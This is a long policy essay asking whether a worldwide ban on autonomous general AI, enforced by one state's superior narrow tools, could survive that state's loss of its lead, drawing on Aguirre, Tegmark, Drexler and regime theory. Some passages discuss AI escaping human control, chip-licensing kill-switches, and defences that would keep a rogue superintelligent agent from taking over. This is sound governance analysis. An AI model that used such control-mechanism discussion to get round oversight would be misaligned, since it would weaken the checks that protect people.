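# Whether an AI restriction regime could outlast its enforcer's technological lead

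## A ban on general AI enforced by one state's better tools

Some writers on AI policy propose a worldwide ban on AI that acts autonomously across many kinds of task, but would allow AI tools that do one kind of work, however well they do it. One possible enforcer is a single state with better tools than any other. Its advantage would shrink as other states improved their own tools and as the banned technology became easier to build. It is unclear whether those states would still obey the ban after that. They might also foresee the decline from the start and comply only until the enforcer could no longer stop them.

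Both worries assume that the enforcing state's tools are good enough on the first day. This is generous, but without it the ban fails at once and there is no later problem to study. No such ban is in force as of December 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and the UK that would forbid superintelligent AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an agreement to hold talks.

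### Narrow tools and general agents

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes a detailed case for banning general-purpose AI and keeping narrow AI. The case starts from how developers train these systems. A narrow system learns one task or a few related ones, and needs retraining before it can do anything else. A chess program may play moves that no human foresees, but it will only play chess. General-purpose systems carry out tasks that nobody trained them for, so their makers cannot list in advance what they might do.

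Narrow AI systems can be powerful. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, is superhuman at its task, though it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023.

Aguirre wants to prevent AI systems that combine autonomy (acting with little human input), generality (a broad scope) and intelligence (competence at mental work), all at or above the level of top human experts. Systems that lack one of the three would stay legal under lighter rules. Examples are a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a program that does nothing but answer hard questions on any subject, which is general and capable but passive. As a backstop, Aguirre would cap the computation that goes into any model, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and the speed at which models run.

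A *narrow tool* is very capable in one domain and pursues no goals of its own across domains. A *general agent* acts autonomously over a wide range of tasks. Aguirre's permitted category, "Tool AI", is wider than narrow tools because it admits fairly general systems as long as people keep guaranteed control over them. He concedes that the border is hard to hold, because pushing autonomy, generality or capability very far tends to raise the other two, and a system that is both general and very capable may be easy to make autonomous. A state that kept improving its tools to police the ban could therefore move its own systems towards that border.

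Aguirre would forbid only general agents, partly because he argues that researchers with good tools can do most of what people hope for from general AI, including in medicine, though more slowly. He also argues that humanity can wait and build general AI later, once somebody knows how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo a mistake.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches the same conclusion by comparing the contest to build general AI with an arms race. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because engineers are closer to building such a system than to controlling it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark would treat AI as regulators treat medicines and aircraft. Developers could sell tools that meet national safety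 standards, but they could not sell general AI or continue its riskiest development until they could offer a numerical guarantee of safety.

According to Tegmark, people who favour racing mostly accept that a machine could escape control but predict that theirs will not. A commenter on his essay thought the disagreement was instead about whether runaway AI would be worse than permanent authoritarian rule. This matters for enforcement because a government that fears its rival's dominance more than runaway AI has little reason to welcome a ban that the rival polices.

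### How better tools could police the ban

An enforcer has to find a hidden project, stop it, and withstand whatever the project's owner does in return.

Finding banned AI work mostly means sorting evidence from satellite images, electricity use, chip shipments and intercepted messages. These are narrow tasks, and single-purpose machines have done similar work before. The devices that British codebreakers built against the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War revealed a great deal of enemy planning. Aguirre describes further methods that depend on the chips themselves. A chip can answer a timed signal, and since nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip can also be designed to run only with a licence that needs regular renewal, so whoever issues the licences can switch a model off by withholding them. Aguirre notes that designers could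 require signatures from several governors at once, so the same hardware would suit one enforcer or a group.

Outside the licensing system, the enforcer would have to stop a project by sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing. It would then face retaliation, which may be a minor worry if the target is a small state. But a nuclear power could respond with nuclear weapons, so the enforcer would need defences it trusted to protect its own cities.

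Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-developed account of how superhuman services might provide protection on this scale. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that very capable AI can arrive as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. People could use those services to simulate attacks and defences, with the simulated physics tilted in the attackers' favour and the defenders given far larger resources. They would then deploy the defences that held by a wide margin. Surveillance would establish an upper bound on what each untrusted actor could physically do, which is easier than guessing at intentions, and well-resourced physical security measures would block the remaining threats. Drexler suggests that a rogue superintelligent agent could then exist without being able to take over.

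The argument applies only partly to a ban among states. Drexler describes defenders who prepare unopposed against a rogue AI agent. If a state built a worldwide system of surveillance and sabotage, other states would be watching, and some would object forcefully. Drexler calls for services that are "impartial, genuinely defensive" because of the security dilemma, the tendency of one side's defences to look like preparations for attack. A country would not see tools for wrecking its data centres as either impartial or defensive.

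Drexler also distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superpower, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an ability that substantially exceeds everyone else's combined, so at most one party can hold it. Enforcement by one state needs something close to a superpower. Suppose the enforcer's detectors would catch a concealed project nine times in ten. Five years later the detectors are better, but rivals' concealment has improved more, and the chance has fallen to one in two. The enforcer has lost much of its control over the others even though its own abilities have not declined.

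### Who would do the enforcing

None of Aguirre, Tegmark and Drexler proposes that a single state enforce the ban. Aguirre wants China and the US each to decide first, for its own reasons, that it does not want superintelligence. They would then make an agreement with each other and other states, with strong verification (the means by which states check that others are keeping the rules). Sovereign states could enforce the agreed rules themselves, without a global body. Aguirre observes in a footnote that armies have chosen not to raise cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, and that attempts to prevent major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. This is why the two decisions come first, and it also counts against trying to hold China or the US to a ban by force.

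Tegmark's proposal is closer to rule by the strong. Both countries would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, and would then have reason to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world". There would be two enforcers, each restrained only by self-interest. Tegmark quotes and rejects a one-sided alternative from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI and use it to make adversaries accept its terms. Amodei's plan is not a model for a ban, because the coalition would gain its advantage by building powerful AI quickly, but he does acknowledge that a lead may be brief.

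Drexler leaves open who would run his security services. He says policy might favour concentrating strong capabilities in one place for central control, or dividing complementary capabilities among several organisations so that they depend on each other.

A ban enforced by one state's superior narrow tools therefore combines Aguirre's and Tegmark's prohibition with something like Drexler's defences, and gives one state control of both, which none of the three proposed. It still deserves attention, because one state's dominance may be the only way for a ban to begin if Washington and Beijing never take Aguirre's two decisions. Even a negotiated ban could depend in practice on whichever member had the best detectors.

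States might also restrain each other's AI projects without a single enforcer or a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to disable any rival's AI project that threatens them, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which threats of sabotage keep every country's AI at a low level. States could make this arrangement more stable by cutting back their AI infrastructure, which would lengthen breakout time, the time a state needs to go from compliance to a finished forbidden system. The main objection, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that sabotage would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. Better surveillance may help a project's owners spot saboteurs, and if projects become hard to hack or damage covertly,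 states could only threaten missile strikes. A lone enforcer would face the same problem, because the tools that find hidden projects can also help protect them.

### Regime, hegemon and lead

Scholars of international relations have long asked whether rules can survive a shift in power. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a *regime* as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of their relations. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct; under an AI ban, one might be that nobody can control a superintelligent agent. Norms are rights and obligations, such as a duty not to build general agents or shelter those who do. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be a rule. The procedures would determine who may change the cap and who decides whether a state has broken it.

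Krasner adds that a regime has to be more than a temporary arrangement that changes with every shift in power or interests. He borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the Korean War the two sides spared certain targets, but each did so from short-term calculation, so the restraint was not a regime. An AI ban that states obey only because they expect to be caught breaking it would not be a regime either. It could become one only if states came to hold the norm for other reasons.

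Susan Strange, quoted by Krasner, considered international regimes "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest changes. Robert Keohane, by contrast, argued that institutions can outlast the dominance of the state that founded them. His view is harder to defend in security, where regimes are scarce, as Jervis pointed out, and states often count a rival's gain as their own loss.

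In these debates, a *hegemon* is a state strong enough to make and uphold the rules of an international order, and willing to do so. The enforcer of an AI ban might be a hegemon, or it might have an edge in only a few technologies. The enforcer's *lead* is its advantage in the capabilities needed for enforcement. One can measure it by how many months or years others need to catch up, or by the enforcer's chance of stopping a violation.

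### Three ways to lose a lead

**Rivals catch up in the same tools.** They do their own research, copy published work, or steal. Their gains help them conceal and defend a project, and eventually threaten the enforcer in return. Catching up usually takes years and leaves traces, so other governments can forecast it. That makes it the natural setting for *waiting out*, which means complying with the ban while enforcement is strong and planning to violate it once enforcement weakens.

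**The forbidden technology gets cheaper to build.** The ban can fail even if nobody matches the enforcer's tools. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, while the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Nobody knows whether the second rate holds for general agents. If it did, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, roughly half of what Aguirre estimates for GPT-4. If the 30 per cent is a fall in hardware prices, each operation would also cost about a sixth as much, and the whole project about one six-hundredth as much. The enforcer would then have to look for modest clusters in ordinary buildings instead of watching a few enormous data centres, and private groups could violate the ban too.

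**The enforcer loses the will to act.** Its voters may tire of the expense, or a new government may decide that another raid is not worth the risk of war. The enforcer may also want a general agent of its own, which it would be well placed to build. A single election can end the will to enforce the ban long before the enforcer's technical lead measurably shrinks. That will can return just as suddenly, so a state waiting for enforcement to lapse would be unwise to rely on such a change.

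### What it means for a ban to outlast the lead

A treaty can remain formally in force for decades after states stop taking it seriously. Krasner says a regime weakens when practice drifts from its rules, even if nobody repeals them. He gives the example of diplomatic protection. Governments bug embassies and send spies under diplomatic cover, but they do so secretly, which leaves the norm intact. When groups seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval, they challenged the norm itself. Similarly, a secret laboratory would violate an AI ban but leave its norm intact, while an open announcement of withdrawal would challenge the norm.

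A stricter meaning is that states keep complying, though the rules may change. Krasner treats a change of rules as a change within a regime if its principles and norms survive, so lowering the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP as algorithms improved would be a sign that the regime was working. Allowing every state to build its own general agents would replace the regime.

In the strictest sense, the ban lasts only as long as nobody builds the forbidden system. Most international rules can survive a few violations, and the rule protecting diplomats has survived a great many. If Aguirre and Tegmark are right about the danger, this ban might not survive one. A private group could build the system even if every state complied. The treaty could also lapse without anyone building the system, because nobody wanted it, as in Aguirre's example of cloned soldiers.

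The ban also does not have to last forever. Aguirre allows that people may one day choose to build a general AI they can really control. Tegmark thinks the benefits would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for. On that estimate, the ban would have to hold for about twenty years, even if the enforcer lost its lead during that time.

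## Regime theory: why institutions can survive the decline of their founder

Economists and political scientists first studied the decline of enforcers in the world economy. Trade and currency exchange were unusually open in the late nineteenth century, when Britain dominated that economy, and in the middle of the twentieth, when the United States did. Scholars built hegemonic stability theory from these two cases. It holds that an open and orderly world economy needs one dominant state to support it.

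*Hegemonic stability theory* recounts that the economist Charles Kindleberger based his version of the theory on the logic of collective goods. Every country gains from stable trade and payments even if it contributes nothing, so each would rather let others provide them. A large enough state gains so much that it will provide them alone if it has to. The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on power, arguing that the dominant state writes rules that suit it and has the means to make others follow them. Inducements also helped secure compliance. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin, 2001) describes how, after the Second World War, the United States offered to lower its trade barriers for countries that kept to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on world trade.

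On either version, order should decay as the dominant state declines, because that state becomes less able and less willing to uphold the rules. An AI ban enforced by one state fits the theory well, since the enforcer would pay for the detectors and risk retaliation while other states benefited from whatever safety the ban produced. If the theory is right, the ban would last about as long as the enforcer's technological lead.

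### Keohane's reply

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) agreed that American power had built the postwar economic institutions and was shrinking, but argued that the institutions did not have to shrink with it. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he had criticized hegemonic stability theory for explaining who supplies international rules but neglecting why other states want them. Like his opponents, Keohane assumed that governments are rational and selfish, so his argument is a fair starting point for an AI ban, which could not rely on goodwill between rivals.

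Keohane begins with the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 1. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But if the game continues indefinitely and the victim of cheating never cooperates again, the cheater gains 1 point once and then loses 1 point in every later round. Two players can therefore deter each other from cheating, without either being dominant, if both value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

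This works best among a few states that can watch each other and expect to keep dealing. Even then, states may fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Keohane illustrates the obstacles with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, and the laundry could protect itself for $20,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued that, given clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining, the two owners would strike a deal without government help. For example, the laundry could pay the factory $15,000 to clean up. Coase's conditions are all missing from world politics, and Keohane thinks states build regimes as partial substitutes for them.

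Keohane's central claim is that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Founding one is hard because states face the mistrust and bargaining costs that an existing regime would reduce. He supports the claim with the economist Oliver Williamson's model of firms that might collude. The model has two stable states, one with much communication and cooperation and one with little. Firms reach the cooperative state only when conditions are very good, but they stay there under conditions that would not have been good enough to get them there. A hegemon might therefore be needed to create a regime but not to maintain it.

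Regimes are useful largely because they give governments information about each other. Buyers of used cars cannot tell a good one from a bad one, so they offer less, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments that cannot judge each other's sincerity likewise turn down deals that would have suited both. A regime sets standards that states can use to judge each other's conduct, and its staff can supply figures that all members trust. Officials who meet for years form friendships and sometimes see each other's confidential papers. Keohane adds that governments that leak have an advantage in reaching agreements, because outsiders can see whether they mean what they promise.

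Regimes also lower transaction costs, the effort and expense of reaching agreements. Members settle general principles once and then apply them to each new dispute. They discuss many related matters in one forum, so a government can concede on one in return for a gain on another. Deals that break the rules become harder to make, because other members treat them as violations.

Building a regime takes a lot of money and effort that nobody can recover. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called such outlays sunk costs. They help an old arrangement survive when keeping it is cheaper than replacing it, provided that the alternative is not much more profitable. Members may therefore keep a regime even if all of them would have preferred somewhat different rules.

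Governments sometimes comply with a rule even when it hurts them. In Keohane's example, a country's manufacturers of nuts and bolts ask for protection from imports. The government might like to help, but it also wants other countries to buy its semiconductors, and it could lose those sales if it broke the trade rules. Such links between issues discourage cheating, but they do not guarantee punishment, because retaliation also hurts the country that carries it out. By the early 1980s GATT members had used their formal right to retaliate only once, without much effect.

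Keohane gives reputation an important role. A state that breaks its word finds it harder to make later agreements, even if nobody punishes it for the offence. He compares this with small societies that have no central government, where others will not deal with people who have a bad name.

### Money, trade and oil in the 1970s

The 1970s offered a test, since the American share of the world economy had fallen well below its postwar peak. Under the monetary rules agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, countries kept their exchange rates fixed and consulted each other before changing them. The United States accepted limits on its own policy for some years and then, on August 15, 1971, broke the rules unilaterally. By 1973 fixed rates had given way to floating ones. The International Monetary Fund, which had overseen the old system, survived. Governments still professed that no country should manipulate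 its exchange rate for national advantage, though Keohane thought they applied this norm more loosely and probably less effectively.

America and Europe became more protectionist in textiles, steel and other struggling industries. Yet the volume of rich countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and in every other year it grew faster than their economies. Even when governments protected industries, they showed some respect for the rules. The United States often negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporting countries instead of imposing import quotas, although quotas would have been simpler and more lucrative. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) points out that the trade regime weakened and widened at the same time, as states complied less with some GATT provisions while negotiating new codes on matters the treaty had barely covered.

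In oil, by contrast, the old arrangement collapsed. A few large companies had restrained competition since agreements in 1928, and they continued to do so after the Second World War. Then producer governments grew more assertive and new companies entered the market. By the late 1960s the companies' arrangement was gone, and no rules accepted by all the important parties had replaced it. Consumer countries later founded the International Energy Agency, whose members promise to share oil in an emergency, but they did so under the pressure of a severe crisis.

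Haggard and Simmons doubt that the postwar oil business was ever a regime. They think the companies' market position and American interests explain what happened, without any shared expectations among governments. If Keohane is right to count it as one, oil supports his theory in one respect, because the regime without a treaty between governments or a permanent organisation ended, while the two that had a treaty and an organisation survived in altered form.

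These cases are less encouraging for an AI ban than for trade regimes. The United States founded the Bretton Woods system and was also the state that abandoned its rules. Keohane's theory explains why weaker members might keep to the rules as the hegemon declines, but the hegemon may leave first. An enforcer that saw its AI lead slipping would be tempted to build a general agent itself while it was still ahead. Governments could also replace fixed exchange rates with floating ones and still have a monetary regime, but an AI ban loosened in the same way would no longer be a ban.

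### Delays, successors and shared aims

In *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982), Krasner calls the delay between a shift in power and a change in the rules a *lag*. He compares power and regimes to tectonic plates, which can stay out of line with each other for some time. He also describes *feedback*, in which a regime alters the distribution of power that produced it.

A long enough lag would suffice for an AI ban, since Tegmark hopes to gain only a couple of decades. Keohane expected a long lag in the postwar economy because officials had built unusually dense networks there, but a new AI regime would start without such networks. Feedback could help more, because a ban that kept rivals from assembling large stocks of advanced chips would slow their progress in the tools that help them hide a project, and so prolong the enforcer's lead. Rivals would notice this, however, and have another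 reason to resent the ban.

A small group of states might also take over from the enforcer. Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, argued that hegemonic stability theory depends on the assumption that states cannot act collectively. If they can, a hegemon's decline may even improve matters. While one state is far ahead, the next few can leave it to maintain the regime. As it weakens, they realise that the regime will fail without them, so they have reason to contribute. The group then shares the burden, and may divide the benefits more fairly than the hegemon did.

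Bailin argues that in the mid-1970s the Group of Seven rich democracies (the G7) took over the management of economic crises from the United States. The group had a clear membership, held most of the world's economic power, and met on a regular schedule after careful preparation. Each member was still tempted to leave the sacrifices to the others. The joint plan agreed at the 1978 Bonn summit, for instance, included a US promise to raise domestic oil prices, which was unpopular at home. Bailin thinks such bargains held together partly because the members met regularly, kept a written record, and were all capitalist democracies.

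A group that took over enforcement of an AI ban would need to include China, which the G7's membership rule excludes. Its members would also be the states most able to build general agents. When G7 governments cheated on an economic plan, their partners had to pay more, but a state that cheated on the ban could leave its partners facing a finished general agent.

The political scientist John Ruggie had already argued that rules outlive a hegemon if the rising powers share its social purpose, meaning its broad idea of what the order is for. As Haggard and Simmons summarise him, the purpose he saw behind postwar trade was open markets, as long as governments could protect their citizens from the worst disruption. They object that hardly any state would reject so general an idea, so an observer who looks for it will nearly always find continuity.

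Under an AI ban, the shared purpose would be narrower and easier to check. The main powers could disagree about democracy and trade as long as they agreed that nobody should build general agents. But if one of them saw the ban mainly as a way to keep it in second place, Ruggie's condition would fail, even if the governments otherwise had much in common.

### Had American power really declined?

*Regimes and the limits of realism* notes that Susan Strange challenged the premise of the debate by denying that any fundamental shift in power had taken place. If the United States was still dominant in the 1970s, the survival of GATT and the International Monetary Fund is little evidence of how institutions fare after hegemony. Bailin cites a similar judgement by Bruce Russett, who found that the American lead had shrunk on nearly every measure but that the United States still ranked first on most.

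The objection is serious, and it applies even more strongly to an AI ban than to trade. A country whose economic lead has shrunk can still have the world's largest market, and its threat to close that market remains effective. But an enforcer with the world's best detection tools may still miss too many hidden projects to enforce an AI ban. Institutions that survived a partial decline in American economic power therefore faced an easier test than an AI regime would.

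John Mearsheimer attacked the belief, common among Western policymakers after the Cold War, that institutions are a key means of keeping the peace. An essay on the website E-IR places him with Strange among those who think institutions merely reflect the distribution of power. On this view, an AI ban would change whenever that distribution did. It might continue to bind weak countries for a long time, while the strongest ones wrote themselves exemptions.

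In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), Keohane reviewed his argument after three decades, asking what he had missed and what he had got right. He still held that cooperation is possible after hegemony.

Regime theory has faced a harder test since about 2000 than it did in the 1970s, when power shifted among allies with similar political systems. Power has since shifted towards China and India, which differ from the older powers, and from each other, in politics, stage of development and ideas about world order. The World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, brought China, India and Brazil into its inner circle, but the enlarged group could not agree. Climate negotiators kept nearly every country in the talks by replacing binding emissions targets with voluntary ones. The United States has itself withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

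These institutions lasted partly by requiring less of their members or covering fewer subjects. Other governments turned to regional agreements. An AI ban could hardly be weakened in either way, because a voluntary limit would not stop a determined state and a regional one would leave the rest of the world free to build the banned systems. The ban would also face the recent kind of power shift, between the United States and China.

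### Why security regimes are rarer

Jervis argued that security regimes are rare because the security dilemma drives states to compete, mistakes are harder to repair than in trade, and governments struggle to judge how much security they have or need. He found one clear success in the Concert of Europe, the arrangement among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars. For a time, they refrained from exploiting each other's weaknesses because they expected the same restraint in return. He did not think US-Soviet relations qualified, because their rules followed so directly from each side's power and interests.

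Economic agreements give governments more time than security agreements do to learn whether they can trust each other. *International cooperation in economic and security affairs* (1984) quotes the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that economic matters leave "a good deal of room for stable expectations". A government that loses a year's exports to a cheating partner can retaliate the next year, but one that restrains its AI programme while a rival secretly finishes a general agent may not get the chance.

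Jervis did not think the subject alone decides the matter, because some security problems involve less conflict than some economic ones. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, lists conditions that help states cooperate: they lose little if others exploit them, gain little by exploiting others, gain much from mutual cooperation, and expect others to cooperate. The security dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack. Choi's study of security institutions over the past two centuries finds that some adapted to shifts in power better than others.

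An AI ban would meet the first two conditions poorly if general agents gave their owner a decisive military advantage. Drexler's defences could help if they protected every member, because each state would then have less to fear from another member's cheating, but defences that protected only the enforcer would leave the others as exposed as before.

### Keohane's mechanisms under an AI ban

The claim that regimes are easier to maintain than to create also applies to an AI ban, but it depends on states having already cooperated. In Williamson's model, firms keep cooperating because they have been communicating and have a record of working together. States that obey a ban only out of fear may never have reached that level of cooperation, in which case they would have no such habit to preserve when the fear wore off. An enforcer that wanted the ban to outlast its lead would have to share decisions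 and information while it was still strong enough to refuse.

Coercion at the start need not prevent an institution from surviving its founder's decline. During and after the Second World War, the United States limited Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made Britain more dependent on American goodwill. Keohane recounts that some in Britain accepted the American economic plan as a costly necessity. The institutions lasted anyway. But Britain also gained a great deal from them and was a military ally of the United States, neither of which would be true of a rival that gave up a promising AI programme under threat.

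Information is the most useful of Keohane's mechanisms here. He cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who asked in 1960 how the United States could prove to the Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. The US government would have to let outsiders check the facts, because telling the truth would not be enough. A government with no forbidden AI project would face the same problem. Inspections and records of chip sales could help it prove its innocence, and they would still work after the enforcer's secret detectors had fallen behind.

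If only the enforcer can find hidden projects and it accuses a rival of running one, other states, like the used-car buyer, cannot tell whether the accusation is true or merely useful to the enforcer. If the enforcer published its evidence, it might reveal how its detectors work and help others evade them. Shared inspections avoid this problem, but governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites.

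Lower transaction costs would help members keep the rules current. They would have to reduce the computing limit as algorithms improved, and a standing organisation could arrange each reduction more easily than a new treaty conference could. But easier negotiations would not give any government a reason to want a lower limit. Members of a body that dealt only with AI would also have fewer concessions to trade than members of GATT, who could exchange concessions on steel for concessions on semiconductors.

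Sunk costs offer weaker protection. The inspectors, registers and laboratories would be worth keeping only while abandoning the restrictions was not much more profitable, and a general agent might be enormously profitable. Some sunk costs would even help a state break out, since the data centres built for legal narrow tools, and the engineers who run them, would still be available if the government decided to leave the regime.

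Linking compliance to other issues, such as trade and finance, could replace part of the enforcer's lead, because it does not depend on superior AI. A state that broke the rules could lose access to foreign markets, loans or chip-making equipment even if its AI tools were as good as anyone's. Other states might also be less reluctant to retaliate than usual, because every country could feel threatened by a forbidden AI project, while no country feels much harm when another protects its makers of nuts and bolts. The threat of these penalties would work best against states that depend heavily on trade and worst against the largest economies, whose customers and suppliers would suffer with them.

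This kind of punishment could come too late to work. Keohane's repeated game depends on later rounds, and he notes in a footnote that cooperation is easier where sudden violence cannot end the game early. A general agent might end it early, because a state that expected its new system to put it beyond retaliation would compare only the immediate payoffs, 4 points for cheating and 3 for cooperating, and cheat. Sanctions would have to hurt the state before it finished the system, so a ban that keeps breakout times long makes them more credible.

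Reputation has a similar weakness. Keohane cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann's point that concern for reputation encourages compliance only when others can see the violation and can still retaliate effectively. Other members would not see a secret project, and if it succeeded, they might no longer be able to retaliate effectively. Reputation would do more to discourage open withdrawal, especially by a government that needed other agreements. The enforcer's own reputation would also suffer if it exempted its systems from the ban, because other members would have less reason to trust it on anything else.

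### Deep agreements need stronger enforcement

All of this assumes that institutions can secure much of the compliance that a hegemon secures through punishment. Some scholars went further, observing that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment rarely plays a part. They concluded that violations usually come from unclear terms, lack of capacity or unexpected social change, and that advice, assistance and openness are the right remedies.

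Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments tend to choose treaties that are easy to comply with. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestra. She counts no more wrong notes than in a district that made no cuts, but overlooks the possibility that her orchestra has switched to easier music.

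They measure difficulty by *depth*, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the effect with a model of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The countries can sustain a cut of 5 per cent if a cheat can expect two periods of punishment. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut they can sustain is 37.19 per cent. Other assumptions would give other figures, but in games of this kind deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

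Arms control before the end of the Cold War was mostly shallow by this standard. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, including those the Soviet Union was already building. The second agreement let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties made large cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as evidence for cooperation without enforcement, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

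Signatories repeatedly cheated on the most ambitious earlier agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The treaty let them convert certain warships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000 tons each. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Better inspections would have solved only part of the problem. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, but domestic politics also discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

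The depth of an AI ban would vary from country to country. The ban would require almost nothing of a state that could not build a general agent anyway, and a great deal of China or the United States. Its depth would also increase as general agents became cheaper, because the ban would then forbid something that more states could do. The penalties needed to deter them would therefore rise as the enforcer lost its ability to impose them. Downs and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which they thought was weakening because the relative cost of nuclear weapons had fallen.

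The regulation of oil tankers is a more hopeful example. For more than twenty years governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but ships went on discharging between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 regulators instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Countries could bar ships without the right certificate from their ports or detain them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the equipment was expensive.

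The tanker rules worked because inspectors could easily see the equipment and many port states could each impose a penalty. Controls on AI chips might share the first advantage if the forbidden work needed large numbers of recognisable chips, but they would lose it as smaller and more ordinary clusters became sufficient. The second is harder to reproduce, because a tanker needs to visit foreign ports to earn money, whereas a government that already owns enough chips can train a model at home.

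Downs and colleagues also suggest that a regime can achieve deeper cooperation by admitting only states that are unlikely to cheat. The WTO can function without every country, but an AI ban that left out the states most likely to build general agents would not address the main danger.

### When members no longer benefit

Keohane concedes that his mechanisms can fail. If a government finds that a regime as a whole no longer benefits it, and the regime is not linked to others, the rational course is to stop complying. In the economic world he describes, the government also has to consider its other agreements, because partners may retaliate there. The threat of retaliation can keep a dissatisfied member complying, but only if retaliation would harm it more than compliance does.

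An AI ban would be vulnerable on both counts. It would be new, and governments often keep security matters apart from trade and finance. More importantly, its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster, whereas exporters earn money from a trade regime every year. Those exporters employ people, complain when a government puts their markets at risk, and help to defend the regime long after its founders have retired. A successful AI ban would create no comparable income, and the companies that hoped to build general agents would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

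The benefit is also hard to withhold. If the ban prevents a worldwide catastrophe, countries that contributed nothing to enforcement are as safe as those that helped enforce it. Keohane notes that successful economic regimes often avoid this problem by attaching private benefits to membership. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and only members of the International Energy Agency can claim oil under its emergency scheme. An AI regime could reserve advanced narrow tools for states in good standing. A country that left would then lose tools it was already using, such as a medical research system or a defence against cyberattack. The arrangement would become less effective as other countries learned to make equally good tools, unless several suppliers agreed to withhold theirs together.

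### What a state would have to believe

Side benefits and penalties can give a government more reason to comply, but they may be small compared with the expected value of a general agent. To see when the ban would serve a state's own interest, suppose that enforcement has disappeared and that only the first general agent matters. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that such a system causes a disaster for everyone, and *D* the loss from that disaster. A state that builds one safely gains *G*, and a state whose rival does so loses *H*. Let *q* be the chance that a rival will build one if this state complies. The payoff from living under the ban is set to zero.

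If the government breaks out, and is sure to finish first, it can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD*. If it complies, it can expect −*q*[(1 − *p*)*H* + *pD*]. Complying is better when

(1 − *q*)*pD* > (1 − *p*)(*G* + *qH*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would be ten times as bad as a safe system would be good, and that losing the race would be as bad as winning it would be good. A government that fully trusts its rivals should comply if it puts the risk of disaster above about 9 per cent. That threshold rises to 23 per cent if the government thinks there is an even chance that a rival will build the system anyway, and to about 66 per cent if it thinks the chance is nine in ten. If the government considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster, the threshold at an even chance rises from 23 to 55 per cent.

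When the danger is great enough, the problem changes from a Prisoners' Dilemma to something like the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare of his own, but anyone who expects the others to leave will go after the hare. No one wants to cheat the others, but each needs assurance that they will stay. Shared inspections could provide that assurance by lowering *q*, without any state needing better AI than the rest.

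In the extreme case, governments may be so convinced of the danger that they would refrain from building the restricted AI whatever their rivals did. Keohane uses the term *harmony* when governments' self-interested policies already suit everyone, and distinguishes it from cooperation, which requires governments to adjust their policies to each other. These governments would need no enforcer, although they might still need to stop private groups.

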